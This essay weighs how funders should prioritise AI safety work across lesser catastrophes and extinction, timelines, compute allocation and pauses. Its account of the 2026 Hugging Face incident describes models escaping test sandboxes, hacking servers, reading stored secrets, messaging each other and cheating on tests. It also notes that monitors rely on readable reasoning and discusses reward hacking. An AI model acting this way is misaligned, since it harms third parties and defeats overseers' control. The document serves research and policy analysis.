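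Some of the money could instead buy computing power, which safety researchers could use straight away if companies released it. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to aligning superintelligence. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that starts with 5% of its computing power in safety research and can divert more from serving customers or from research that makes its AI more capable. In the model, diverting the equivalent of about two months of customer services, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. Diverting computing power early helps more because what researchers learn makes every later stage safer.

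Those gains are enormous for a modest sacrifice, but they too depend on an assumption about how well safety research works, and Gan presents them as a scenario rather than a forecast. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats the productivity of safety research as unknown, which is closer to a funder's position. A funder who doesn't know how much safety the next $100 million will buy can still increase the budget in steps and check what each step achieved. This would also produce some of the evidence about effectiveness that every calculation here lacks.

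## Does the same safety work reduce both kinds of risk?

Money spent on preventing extinction may also prevent smaller disasters, because the same fault in an AI system can cause harm on very different scales. Some safety work reduces both risks, but some reduces one and does almost nothing about the other, so a funder may still need to know which harm is worse.

### What each kind of work prevents

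Alignment research can reduce both kinds of risk. Suppose training rewards an AI agent for finishing its task and doesn't penalise it for breaking rules. The agent may learn to break rules whenever this helps. A weak agent might then copy an answer from a website, while a stronger one might break into another company's servers to look for it. An agent that could defeat all opposition might kill the people in its way. Training agents to stop and ask for help when a task is impossible would make all these harms less likely, as long as the training still worked on more capable agents.

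Some methods of preventing misuse also work against harms of every size. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, point out that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text they learn from. Developers can filter such text out before training, and they can do the same with instructions for making a pathogen.

Tests for dangerous abilities show developers which safeguards a system needs, though they don't make it safer by themselves. If testing shows that a model is good at breaking into computers, its developer has a reason to guard against criminals who would use it for extortion and against the model escaping. Security measures that stop thieves from copying a model's weights keep it away from terrorists, and limits on what a model can access make it harder for a misaligned one to spread.

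These protections can be expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed to monitor its models for dangerous behaviour at roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. A company that worried only about customer complaints might not pay that much, but the expense is easier to justify if the same monitoring also makes a takeover less likely.

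Product safeguards, such as filters on what users can ask and standing instructions that tell a chatbot how to behave, mainly prevent lesser harms. In one of its cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI found that running its models with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce their tendency to break into computer infrastructure more than 100-fold. But companies often test their most capable systems before adding these safeguards, and a takeover could begin during such a test.

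Plans for restoring services after an attack have a narrower use. Offline copies of hospital records shorten the disruption from a cyberattack but don't make one less likely. They are no use after extinction, and they help little while a hostile AI still controls the hospital's computers. If the accumulative hypothesis is right and many smaller harms can add up to a collapse, quick repairs might also make the worst outcomes a little less likely.

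Some alignment research is mainly for systems that exceed human ability. Training chatbots on human ratings works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise a system that knows more than its supervisor. In one method, called debate, the system defends its answer against another system, often a copy of itself. A person who couldn't have judged the answer directly then decides which side won.

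Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe sandwiching, a way to test such methods. Researchers choose a subject in which the model knows more than the supervisor but less than an expert, such as medicine when the supervisor has no medical training. The supervisor tries to get good answers from the model, and the expert checks them. Researchers can't run the same check on a system that knows more than every expert, so a method's success in medicine is only indirect evidence that it would control a superintelligence.

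Refuges do even less about lesser harms, since they turn an extinction into a catastrophe with a few survivors.

A method's place in this list can change. An alignment technique that works on today's chatbots but fails on more capable systems is a product safeguard. A funder who thinks the technique has a 30% chance of still working on a superintelligence should credit it with 30% of the takeover protection it would give if it were certain to work.

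### Choosing between two programmes

Suppose programme A reduces the chance of a lesser catastrophe by 1 percentage point and the chance of extinction by 0.05 points. Programme B costs the same and reduces them by 0.1 and 0.2 points. If L is how bad the lesser catastrophe would be and E is how bad extinction would be, B is better when

0.1L + 0.2E > 1L + 0.05E

which simplifies to E > 6L. A funder should therefore choose B only if extinction is more than six times as bad as the lesser catastrophe. For someone who counts only the deaths of people now alive, the choice depends on how deadly the lesser catastrophe would be.

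| Deaths in the lesser catastrophe, out of 8 billion people | How many times worse extinction is | Better programme |
|---|---|---|
| 80 million | 100 | B |
| 800 million | 10 | B |
| 1.33 billion | 6 | Equal |
| 4 billion | 2 | A |

Counting future people could change the last row. Extinction would be more than six times as bad as a disaster that killed half of humanity if it prevented more than 16 billion future lives and the survivors of the smaller disaster recovered fully. Sixteen billion is only about 120 years of births at the present rate, though the threshold would be higher if it allowed for births lost during the recovery.

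The result also depends on the overlap. If A reduced the chance of extinction by 0.15 points instead of 0.05, B would be better only if extinction were more than 18 times as bad. If A reduced it by 0.2 points, as much as B does, A would be better no matter how bad extinction was. Evidence about how well A's methods work on more capable systems could therefore settle the choice for people who will never agree about the value of future generations. The figures in this example are invented, and nobody has measured the equivalents for a real programme.

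### Whether AI safety should be one field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think AI safety should be defined as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI. Their definition covers studies of algorithmic bias as well as studies of whether AI systems would seek power. They write that many safety researchers would accept this definition but in practice reserve the term "AI safety" for work on catastrophes that future systems might cause.

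Those who want a broad definition of AI safety have practical reasons. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and its methods can apply to harms of any size. If the field covered only future catastrophes, researchers would have to argue that their results will carry over to future systems. Those already worried about catastrophe are the most likely to make that argument, so two papers with similar experiments could end up in different fields. A narrow definition could also let AI companies talk about distant dangers while resisting rules about the harm their products do now.

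One worry is that a broad field of AI safety would neglect catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority and would still get funding if it did the most to reduce harm. They suspect that such work often has no more merit than other work.

That reply assumes that funders can judge merit fairly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves note that research is easier to assess when it concerns systems that exist. A committee might therefore prefer a filter that measurably reduces fraud to a method for supervising superintelligence, even if the latter had greater expected value. Funders could accept the broad definition and still reserve some money for work whose results nobody can check yet. They would also have to decide how much worse extinction is than fraud, because no definition of the field settles that.

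A review of the academic literature supports the claim that safety research is already broad. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two databases in November 2023 and found 2,666 papers. They added 117 more by following references from 11 influential works. After screening them all, they kept 383 and sorted them into eight types of risk.

The largest group of papers dealt with "noise and outliers", such as mislabelled data that makes an AI less accurate. The smallest dealt with "undesirable behaviour", a category that includes papers on AI systems that tamper with their own reward signal and the papers that discuss existential risk directly. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) adds that only a very small fraction of the 383 papers dealt explicitly with extinction, and that about two-thirds proposed or tested ways to reduce a risk.

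These counts depend partly on how Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched. They looked for papers about AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is common in research on noisy data. They also left out online forums and most papers without peer review, where much of the work on misaligned superintelligence appears. The review shows that many academics work on AI safety without studying extinction, but it doesn't show that their work makes extinction less likely, since an AI that copes better with mislabelled photographs may be no less likely to seek power.

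Kasirzadeh considers the objection that fixes for today's AI won't work on superintelligence. She answers that safety engineering has always been gradual. Early aircraft inspections developed into today's strict standards because engineers learned from decades of failures. But engineers could learn from each crash because it left nearly all of humanity alive and in control of the other planes. Her comparison is therefore a better argument for a broad field for recoverable harms than for a takeover.

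### Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

In May 2023, heads of AI companies and many researchers signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan replied that other risks from AI were as important and much more urgent, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). Soon afterwards, *Nature* published an editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

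Lazar and colleagues argued that a malicious or careless person using AI would be far more likely than a rogue AI to cause the same harms, and to do so much earlier. They also suspected that rules designed for rogue AI would strengthen the companies whose leaders had signed the statement. Lazar and colleagues wrote that if the signatories really thought existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once. They inferred that most signatories thought runaway AI would require an unpredictable scientific advance. In the meantime, governments could build institutions that reduce present harms and prepare for new ones.

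The point about malicious people is still a good reason to fund work that protects against both misuse and takeover. The claim about urgency is less convincing now. By August 2026, OpenAI wrote that the abilities of its current models made a loss of control possible, although it meant incidents far smaller than extinction.

Experiments can partly answer whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated statements about what AI could do, how likely this was within ten years and how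 much it would matter. For immediate harms, the table shows how far the ratings of people who had read about existential threats were above or below the control group's.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

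After adjustment for the large number of tests, only the +0.18 is clearly more than chance, and it counts against the idea of a distraction. The −0.42 in Study 2 goes the other way but falls just short of the usual standard of evidence. Study 3, which had more participants, found no such drop. In every group in that study, people also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

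The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. But many critics worry mainly about competition for research money and lawmakers' time. A senator who worries about both extinction and biased software may have time to draft only one bill. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions just after people read the headlines, so their results can't show what happens to budgets over several years.

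People who want action against extinction might do better to talk about more familiar harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. A campaign about these harms would help to prevent extinction only if it led to measures that also reduce that risk. A law that protected teenagers from flattering chatbots, for example, might leave a company free to train a superintelligence.

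### Alignment work that might hasten the danger

The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks some alignment work makes extinction more likely. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that the main danger is the power superintelligence would give to whoever or whatever used it. An obedient system could help a cult design a virus, so human control of AI would not be enough to keep people safe.

Nielsen's main example is the method of training chatbots on human ratings, which Christiano began developing in the mid-2010s. It made chatbots much more polite, and Nielsen thinks it was crucial to ChatGPT's launch. ChatGPT's success then attracted money and talent to a race towards superintelligence. Alignment research that makes AI pleasant to use can therefore lead to dangerous abilities sooner, even if it makes each product safer.

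Nielsen also expects other people to remove the protections. Armies and intelligence agencies will want systems that answer questions a public chatbot refuses, and they can adapt the same training methods to build them. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars was enough to retrain a freely available model to be far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic agent.

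Suppose programme A in the earlier example still prevents lesser catastrophes but also makes AI products more attractive, and so raises the chance of extinction by 0.05 points instead of lowering it. B is then better if extinction is more than 3.6 times as bad as the lesser catastrophe. If extinction is more than 20 times as bad, A does more harm than good, and a funder should refuse to support it even if the money has no other use.

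Nielsen's argument is weak on how much alignment research speeds up progress. Companies had strong commercial reasons to make chatbots polite and would probably have found a way without safety researchers, perhaps a year or two later. A short delay can be valuable if people use it well, but a world that got the same powerful systems later and knew less about how to align them might be worse off. Nielsen grants that alignment work reduces some risks and says he hopes he is wrong about the rest.

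He suggests that people who want to reduce the risk ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens governance and defences elsewhere. By that test, screening orders for synthetic DNA would be safer to fund than making a company's chatbot more reliable. Screening would also reduce both kinds of harm, because it could stop a pathogen that would kill thousands as well as one that would kill billions.

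### What the Hugging Face incident led to

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of the isolated computers where the company was testing their hacking skills and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private collections of code. They also read 956 secrets, such as passwords, stored on OpenAI's own systems, and no human had told them to do any of this.

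The incident was tiny compared with a global catastrophe, and OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls it a "warning shot" for the company and the world. The models were trying to cheat on difficult tests, including some that may have had no solution, rather than to seize power, and the break-in didn't improve their scores. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating. This kind of fault could cause a small accident in a weak system and a disaster in a strong one.

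OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams noticed that a model was leaving messages for others and that models were reaching the internet without permission. Axios reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but staff decided the test didn't need to stop. According to OpenAI's public account, the leaders who responded to a related problem in early July didn't know how significant the messages were. OpenAI's security monitoring caught the activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

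The independent investigation was also limited. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and June, so most of what outsiders know about why nobody acted on those warnings comes from OpenAI.

OpenAI's response was much larger than the damage. It stopped one type of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It moved staff to safety and security work and began to require monitoring of tests that had gone without it. It now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed that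 their own models had hacked real systems during testing.

The incident may not explain all of this, because OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model that wasn't involved in the attack, might have reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's policy calls "Critical". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the attack had made them more urgent. The pause was the first time the company had halted any AI development over safety. Since the incident and the evidence about Astra came within weeks of each other, nobody can tell how much OpenAI would have done in response to either alone.

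OpenAI says the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because the company had improved its monitors using lessons from the same incident. The monitors also rely partly on reading models' written reasoning, and a more capable system might not write about its actions as openly as these models did in July.

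### Would a warning come in time?

A small disaster can prevent a larger one only if it happens first and people understand and correct its cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of an AI takeover is 10%, that half of all takeovers would follow a visible smaller incident, and that people would respond well enough to prevent 40% of those. Warnings would then prevent a fifth of takeovers and lower the risk to 8%. The Hugging Face incident suggests that the response matters as much as the warning, since staff saw signs for weeks before they understood them.

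A warning can also lead to the wrong correction. After July, a company could have trained its models to stop leaving messages for each other without changing whatever made them cheat. The models might then have cheated in a way that was harder to notice. OpenAI says it now rewards models for reporting that a task is impossible, which addresses the cause more directly. But other companies will benefit only if they do something similar.

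If small disasters do teach people something, preventing them also removes some protection against extinction. Suppose a lesser catastrophe would frighten governments into reforms that cut the later risk of extinction by 5 percentage points. Programme A makes such a catastrophe 1 percentage point less likely, so it would lose an expected 0.05 points of that protection, which would cancel its whole reduction in the risk of extinction. Programme B would lose only 0.005 points, leaving a reduction of 0.195 points. B would then be better than A if extinction were more than about 4.6 times as bad as the lesser catastrophe.

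That doesn't justify letting a disaster happen, because people can often learn the same lesson with much less harm. Kasirzadeh proposes a confidential database of near misses like the one in aviation. OpenAI learned a great deal from the Hugging Face incident, which killed no one, and it might have learned much of the same without an attack on another company if it had paid attention to the signs in May sooner.

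The harder objection is that a takeover might allow no second attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares make this central to their case, and Nielsen, for a related reason, doubts that people can keep solving problems as they appear. Countries did this with ozone damage by agreeing to phase out the chemicals responsible, but Nielsen thinks the approach would work for AI only if it improves slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

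Warnings are still useful despite this objection, because an AI that tries to seize power too early, or cheats visibly, gives evidence about what a stronger one might do. But as in Bensinger's example of the general, a weak system's good behaviour is poor evidence of what it will do once it is strong enough to win. Research on supervising very capable systems therefore has to start before any incident shows the need for it. Since nobody knows whether a takeover would come with a warning, a funder has reason to support both that research and the many partial measures MacAskill recommends, which would make a warning easier to notice and act on.

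### The harm at which rules already apply

Laws and company policies can require safeguards before any disaster has happened. Those that now exist set their thresholds far below extinction.

| Rule | Harm or ability that it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI act | A single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion in damage | Large developers must publish how they manage the risk |
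| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, overall scope | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | The company tracks abilities that could lead to such harm |
| The same framework, "High" level | An ability that could add to existing routes to such harm | Safeguards before release |
| The same framework, "Critical" level in cybersecurity | A model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step | Safeguards during development as well as before release |

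The damage threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is at least 100 times California's, but still far below the death of a tenth of humanity. A company that followed either rule would have to take precautions against lesser harms even if it never considered extinction. Many of those precautions, such as testing models and storing their weights securely, would also make a takeover less likely.

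OpenAI's two levels are based on what a model can do, so a company can act on them before anyone is hurt. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company had already tightened its controls in August, while the evidence was still preliminary. A rule like this could work even if a takeover gave no warning, as long as the tests detected the dangerous ability and the company kept to its policy. OpenAI wrote the policy and can change it, and it said in August it would do so.

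California's threshold and the overall scope of OpenAI's framework both depend on deaths, injuries and dollars of damage, so a gradual loss of control might never meet either standard. A test for hacking ability might catch a system that seized control by breaking into computers, but not one that people had willingly given control.

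## How do AI timelines change what should come first?

AI timelines are estimates of when AI of a given power will arrive. They matter to a funder because a programme that needs ten years can't help if the danger comes in two. Funders can also use them to estimate how long people will live alongside AI that could kill millions but couldn't take over.

### How far apart the forecasts are

Forecasts differ by decades, partly because they define powerful AI differently. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who work with the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predict that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work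 will arrive before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. Portfolio reports much later dates from the AI Impacts survey of December 2024. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but their 50% date for automating every occupation was 2098.

Recent progress gives some support to the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected too little. Heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that the fastest forecasts rely on benchmarks with clear-cut tasks. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google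 show AI completing much shorter tasks in messier real work. Both could be right if most people expected too little and the boldest forecasters expected too much.

The forecasts also change quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the project changed its forecasts only slightly. By November, Lifland had moved his date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, mainly because the research organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. A ten-year plan that depended on any of these dates could have looked wrong within months.

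### What an earlier date changes

If the most capable AI systems are far off, weaker ones have more years in which to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, suggests that weaker systems could spread the ability to make biological weapons, control swarms of armed drones, disrupt politics or raise international tension until a major war breaks out. If they carried a 1% risk of a global catastrophe each year, the total risk would be 2% over two years and 18% over twenty. The risk of an AI takeover might not accumulate in the same way, because it may depend mostly on how well people have aligned the first systems capable of a takeover. Long timelines therefore tend to increase lesser harms' share of the total danger.

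Research also takes time to produce useful results. Better security and monitoring can help within months, while a student who starts a doctorate on supervising superintelligence in 2027 may finish in 2031. Short timelines make funding the student a worse investment, even for someone who cares only about extinction. Since security and monitoring protect against harms of many sizes, people who disagree about how bad extinction is may fund much the same work if they expect powerful AI soon.

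An extra dollar or researcher may make more difference if timelines are short, because less other safety work will be done before powerful AI arrives. Suppose the field spends $2 billion by then if timelines are short and $20 billion if they are long. If each doubling of total spending reduces the risk by the same amount, an extra $10 million does about ten times as much good in the short case. But the money has to reach people who can use it in time, and there may not be enough of them.

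Decisions made close to the arrival of powerful AI could be especially important. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up sharply once researchers can study the actual system instead of guessing what it will be like. He thinks this faster progress might last weeks or months. An experienced team that was ready when it began might achieve more than a larger team formed a year later.

If powerful AI arrives early, people also have less time to learn from smaller failures. After an incident like the Hugging Face attack, they have to find the cause, test a fix and persuade other companies to adopt it. If that takes two years and powerful AI arrives in one, what they learn may do little to prevent a takeover. A funder who expects this has more reason to prepare for failures that nobody has seen yet.

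### A quick programme and a slow one

Suppose a quick programme cuts the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point if powerful AI comes early and by 0.3 points if it comes late. A slow programme costs the same and cuts the risk by nothing if AI comes early and by 0.8 points if it comes late. If p is the chance of early arrival, the quick programme is better when

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.3 > (1 − p) × 0.8

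which simplifies to p > 1/3.

| Chance that powerful AI comes early | Average cut from the quick programme | Average cut from the slow programme |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.44 points | 0.64 points |
| 33.3% | 0.53 points | 0.53 points |
| 50% | 0.65 points | 0.40 points |
| 65% | 0.76 points | 0.28 points |

If "early" means that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028, the range of probabilities Lifland and colleagues give is entirely above one third, though its lower end is only just above. Someone who expects such AI around 2042 would probably put the chance of early arrival well below one third and should choose the slow programme.

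The threshold depends just as much on how well the quick programme works. Zvi writes that he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody builds it in 2027. If the quick programme cut the risk by just 0.2 points in the early case, it would be the better choice only if early arrival were more than 71% likely. So even a funder who expects AI to arrive soon may do more good by preparing for the cases in which there is still time.

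The example has so far assumed that both programmes prevent the same harm. If instead the quick one prevents only catastrophes that leave survivors, and the slow one prevents only extinction, the choice also depends on how much worse extinction is. If it is twice as bad as the lesser catastrophe, the quick programme is better only when early arrival is more than 57% likely. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold is 89%. A funder who is 95% sure that AI will come early should choose the quick programme in either case, but one who thinks the chance is 60% should choose it in the first case and the slow programme in the second.

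Funders can also support both programmes. Zvi thinks a plan should work whether or not AI arrives in 2027. The first few million dollars spent on each programme will probably do more good than the last few, so dividing the money is often better than spending it all on the programme suited to the more likely date.

### The risk within one's own lifetime

People who expect powerful AI within a few decades may not need to consider future generations to make preventing extinction a priority. In *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, Nanda says he isn't really a longtermist and has some sympathy with person-affecting views, yet he works full-time on AI safety. He argues that a 1% chance of AI causing extinction within his lifetime, or a 0.1% chance of a biological disaster doing so, is enough to justify spending a career on prevention. A 1% chance would mean an expected 80 million deaths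 among people alive today, and his own estimate for AI is about 10–20%.

Scott Alexander similarly argues in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* that people who count only the near future will rarely choose different projects from those who count the distant future. Misaligned AI might kill his readers and everyone they know, and he cites Ajeya Cotra's estimates of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and 50% by 2052. To find a case where the two groups disagree, he has to imagine a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and a 1% chance of preventing a war that would kill 10 billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the options are equal for people who count only present lives, but longtermists would much prefer the chance of preventing the war.

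As in Jones's model, though, counting only present lives gives extinction no priority over lesser harms with the same expected deaths. Nanda grants that the case for worrying about a disaster that kills almost everyone is much stronger than the case for worrying about one that kills everyone, including farmers in Australia and crews in submarines. He says the difference doesn't matter much to him, because the collapse of civilisation would be terrible even if temporary.

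The argument depends on timelines because its 1% is the chance that powerful AI arrives within someone's lifetime multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone. If the second chance is 10%, the first must be at least 10%. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* makes a smaller claim, that superintelligence has at least a 1% chance of arriving within five years. With a 1% chance of arrival, a 10% chance of extinction afterward would make the total only 0.1%, or 8 million expected deaths. A critic in the discussion of *The basic argument for AI safety* replies that superintelligence is unlikely to arrive in any particular decade, given how many decades it could arrive in. That is a fair starting point without other information, but recent progress in AI is evidence that the next few decades are unlike most others.

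MacAskill replied to Alexander that the agreement between people who care about the near future and those who care about the distant future is fragile. If AI progress slowed considerably, people who had joined the field only because AI might kill them soon could lose interest, while longtermists would still have reason to work on the next most important problem. He also feared that some people would decide the danger was small compared with what aligned AI could do for them, and would try to speed AI up.

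Spending money on a danger, even a large one, is worthwhile only if somebody has a workable plan for reducing it. Alexander puts the cost of saving 7,000 lives through effective charities at $30 million, or about $4,300 each. To match that, a $100 million safety programme would have to cut the chance of extinction by about 1 in 340,000. Nobody can measure a change that small, and Alexander doubts that anyone can reliably calculate numbers that low. Some people in the field also think careless safety work could increase the danger. Someone already working on another large and neglected problem, such as the treatment of farm animals, would need to compare what each kind of work can achieve before switching.

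### Spending now or later

Money that a foundation keeps can earn interest, but it may be useless for safety once powerful AI has arrived. If investments return 5% a year and the chance of arrival next year is h, a dollar kept for a year is worth, on average,

(1 − h) × $1.05

That is less than a dollar if h is above 4.8%, and about 74 cents if h is 30%. The calculation leaves out reasons to wait, such as the chance that better projects will appear or that the field can't yet use more money well.

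Just before ChatGPT was released, Cook and Corlouer (2022) built a more detailed model in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. In it, a philanthropist chooses a spending schedule to make the safe development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as likely as possible. Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that funders together should spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and up to 35% in some cases. Funders were then spending at most 3%. The best schedule usually did 5–15% better than spending only the interest. Cook and Corlouer note that earlier estimates of just over 1% a year did not account for AI timelines in as much detail.

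Two months later, Cook (2022) used the model in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* to estimate the benefit of correcting a mistaken timeline. A funder who went from being nearly certain of medium timelines to being nearly certain of short ones, and changed the spending schedule accordingly, gained 40% by the model's measure of success. The opposite change gained 20%. With the parameter values Cook thought most likely, spending too slowly therefore reduced success more than spending too quickly.

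These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the available money, the projects on offer and the forecasts have all changed. Some other models are also poorly suited to the present choice. For example, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* has donors decide once per decade how much to spend, so it can't help somebody choose between 2027 and 2028. In Jones's model, people can spend every year, and the best yearly budget is larger when the danger is nearer.

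### How long people now alive should wait

Bostrom reaches a conclusion like the one MacAskill feared. He considers only people who exist now and compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks aligned superintelligence could prevent most deaths from ageing and disease.

He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, if their risk of death stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that building it immediately kills everyone, building it gives people more expected years of life when

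(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so they should accept any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

But people can also wait while safety research reduces the risk. The table below applies Bostrom's assumptions about length of life, without discounting later years, to two starting risks.

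| Cut in the remaining AI risk each year | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% | Best wait if the risk starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 9.4 years | None |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 1.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1 year |

People should stop waiting when another year would raise their chance of dying before the wait ends by about as much as it would lower their chance of being killed by AI. If safety research is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, they don't need to wait long. Bostrom finds that in this simple version, the best wait is longer if people discount later years by 3% or value the first extra decade of life more than the hundredth. It is shorter if they expect a much better life afterwards.

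Someone who counts future generations would usually wait much longer, because the deaths of individuals don't end humanity's future. If the risk of extinction from causes other than AI is 0.1% a year, and safety research cuts an initial 50% risk from AI by a tenth each year, the best wait would be about 38 years, compared with 9.4 for the people in Bostrom's model. Bostrom leaves this view for future work, and in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he warns that the best date, all things considered, depends on factors he hasn't covered.

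The model also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. By the same arithmetic, killing 97 people in every 100 would be acceptable if the other three lived for another 1,400 years. Most people would reject this, which suggests that they don't judge such choices only by average years gained. A defender of the model could answer that sharing a risk is fairer than sacrificing most people for a few, but the model doesn't account for fairness.

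Like the cost-benefit test based on deaths, the model leaves out AI takeovers that spare people. An AI that permanently seized power but cured ageing would count as a success by Bostrom's measure.

Bostrom points out that older people have more to gain from an early launch because they are more likely to die while they wait, but not all of them want one. Haggstrom, who is 58, says in *Full speed ahead* that he finds the case for speeding up AI in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* raises the related worry that selfish people who value their own survival may accept larger risks than humanity as a whole should. Better safety techniques could then encourage them to launch sooner, which would cancel some of the techniques' benefit.

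### Slowing down as a safety investment

A funder can also try to delay advanced AI. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. Zvi reports that Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Others propose slowing progress rather than stopping it. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has published a second essay on pacing AI development, with five proposals for legislation. OpenAI has suggested tracking progress by how well its models predict text, which could give companies a common measure for setting any limit.

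Delay makes slow research more useful. In the two-programme example, a pause that reduced the chance of early arrival from 50% to 20% would raise the slow programme's average cut in risk from 0.4 to 0.64 points. The gain would be smaller if the pause stopped researchers from using the AI systems they needed to study.

A pause also has a downside for people now alive. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, a one-year delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many lives as it lost. If the pause prevented only a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, it would have to cut the risk of that disaster by 7.8 points. Both figures probably overstate the reduction needed, since even superintelligence would need time to develop cures and get them to everyone. But a pause is still much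 easier to justify by the danger of extinction than by a lesser catastrophe, even without counting future generations.

Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. It might prolong the period when AI can help make biological weapons but can't provide a defence against them. It might also bind only the most cautious companies, while others carried on. Lifland and colleagues worry that China could steal the methods for training a superhuman AI researcher, or even the model itself. This risk is a reason to improve security before building such a model, but it is also why they don't consider a pause by American companies sufficient.

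Another objection is that governments shouldn't impose large burdens because of probabilities that nobody can justify. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that estimates of extinction risk don't come from a validated method, and that a democratic state owes people reasons they can assess when it limits their freedom. The objection is stronger against a compulsory pause than against funding research, which restricts nobody. But it doesn't show that the risk is low, and a government that waited for reliable probabilities might act too late.

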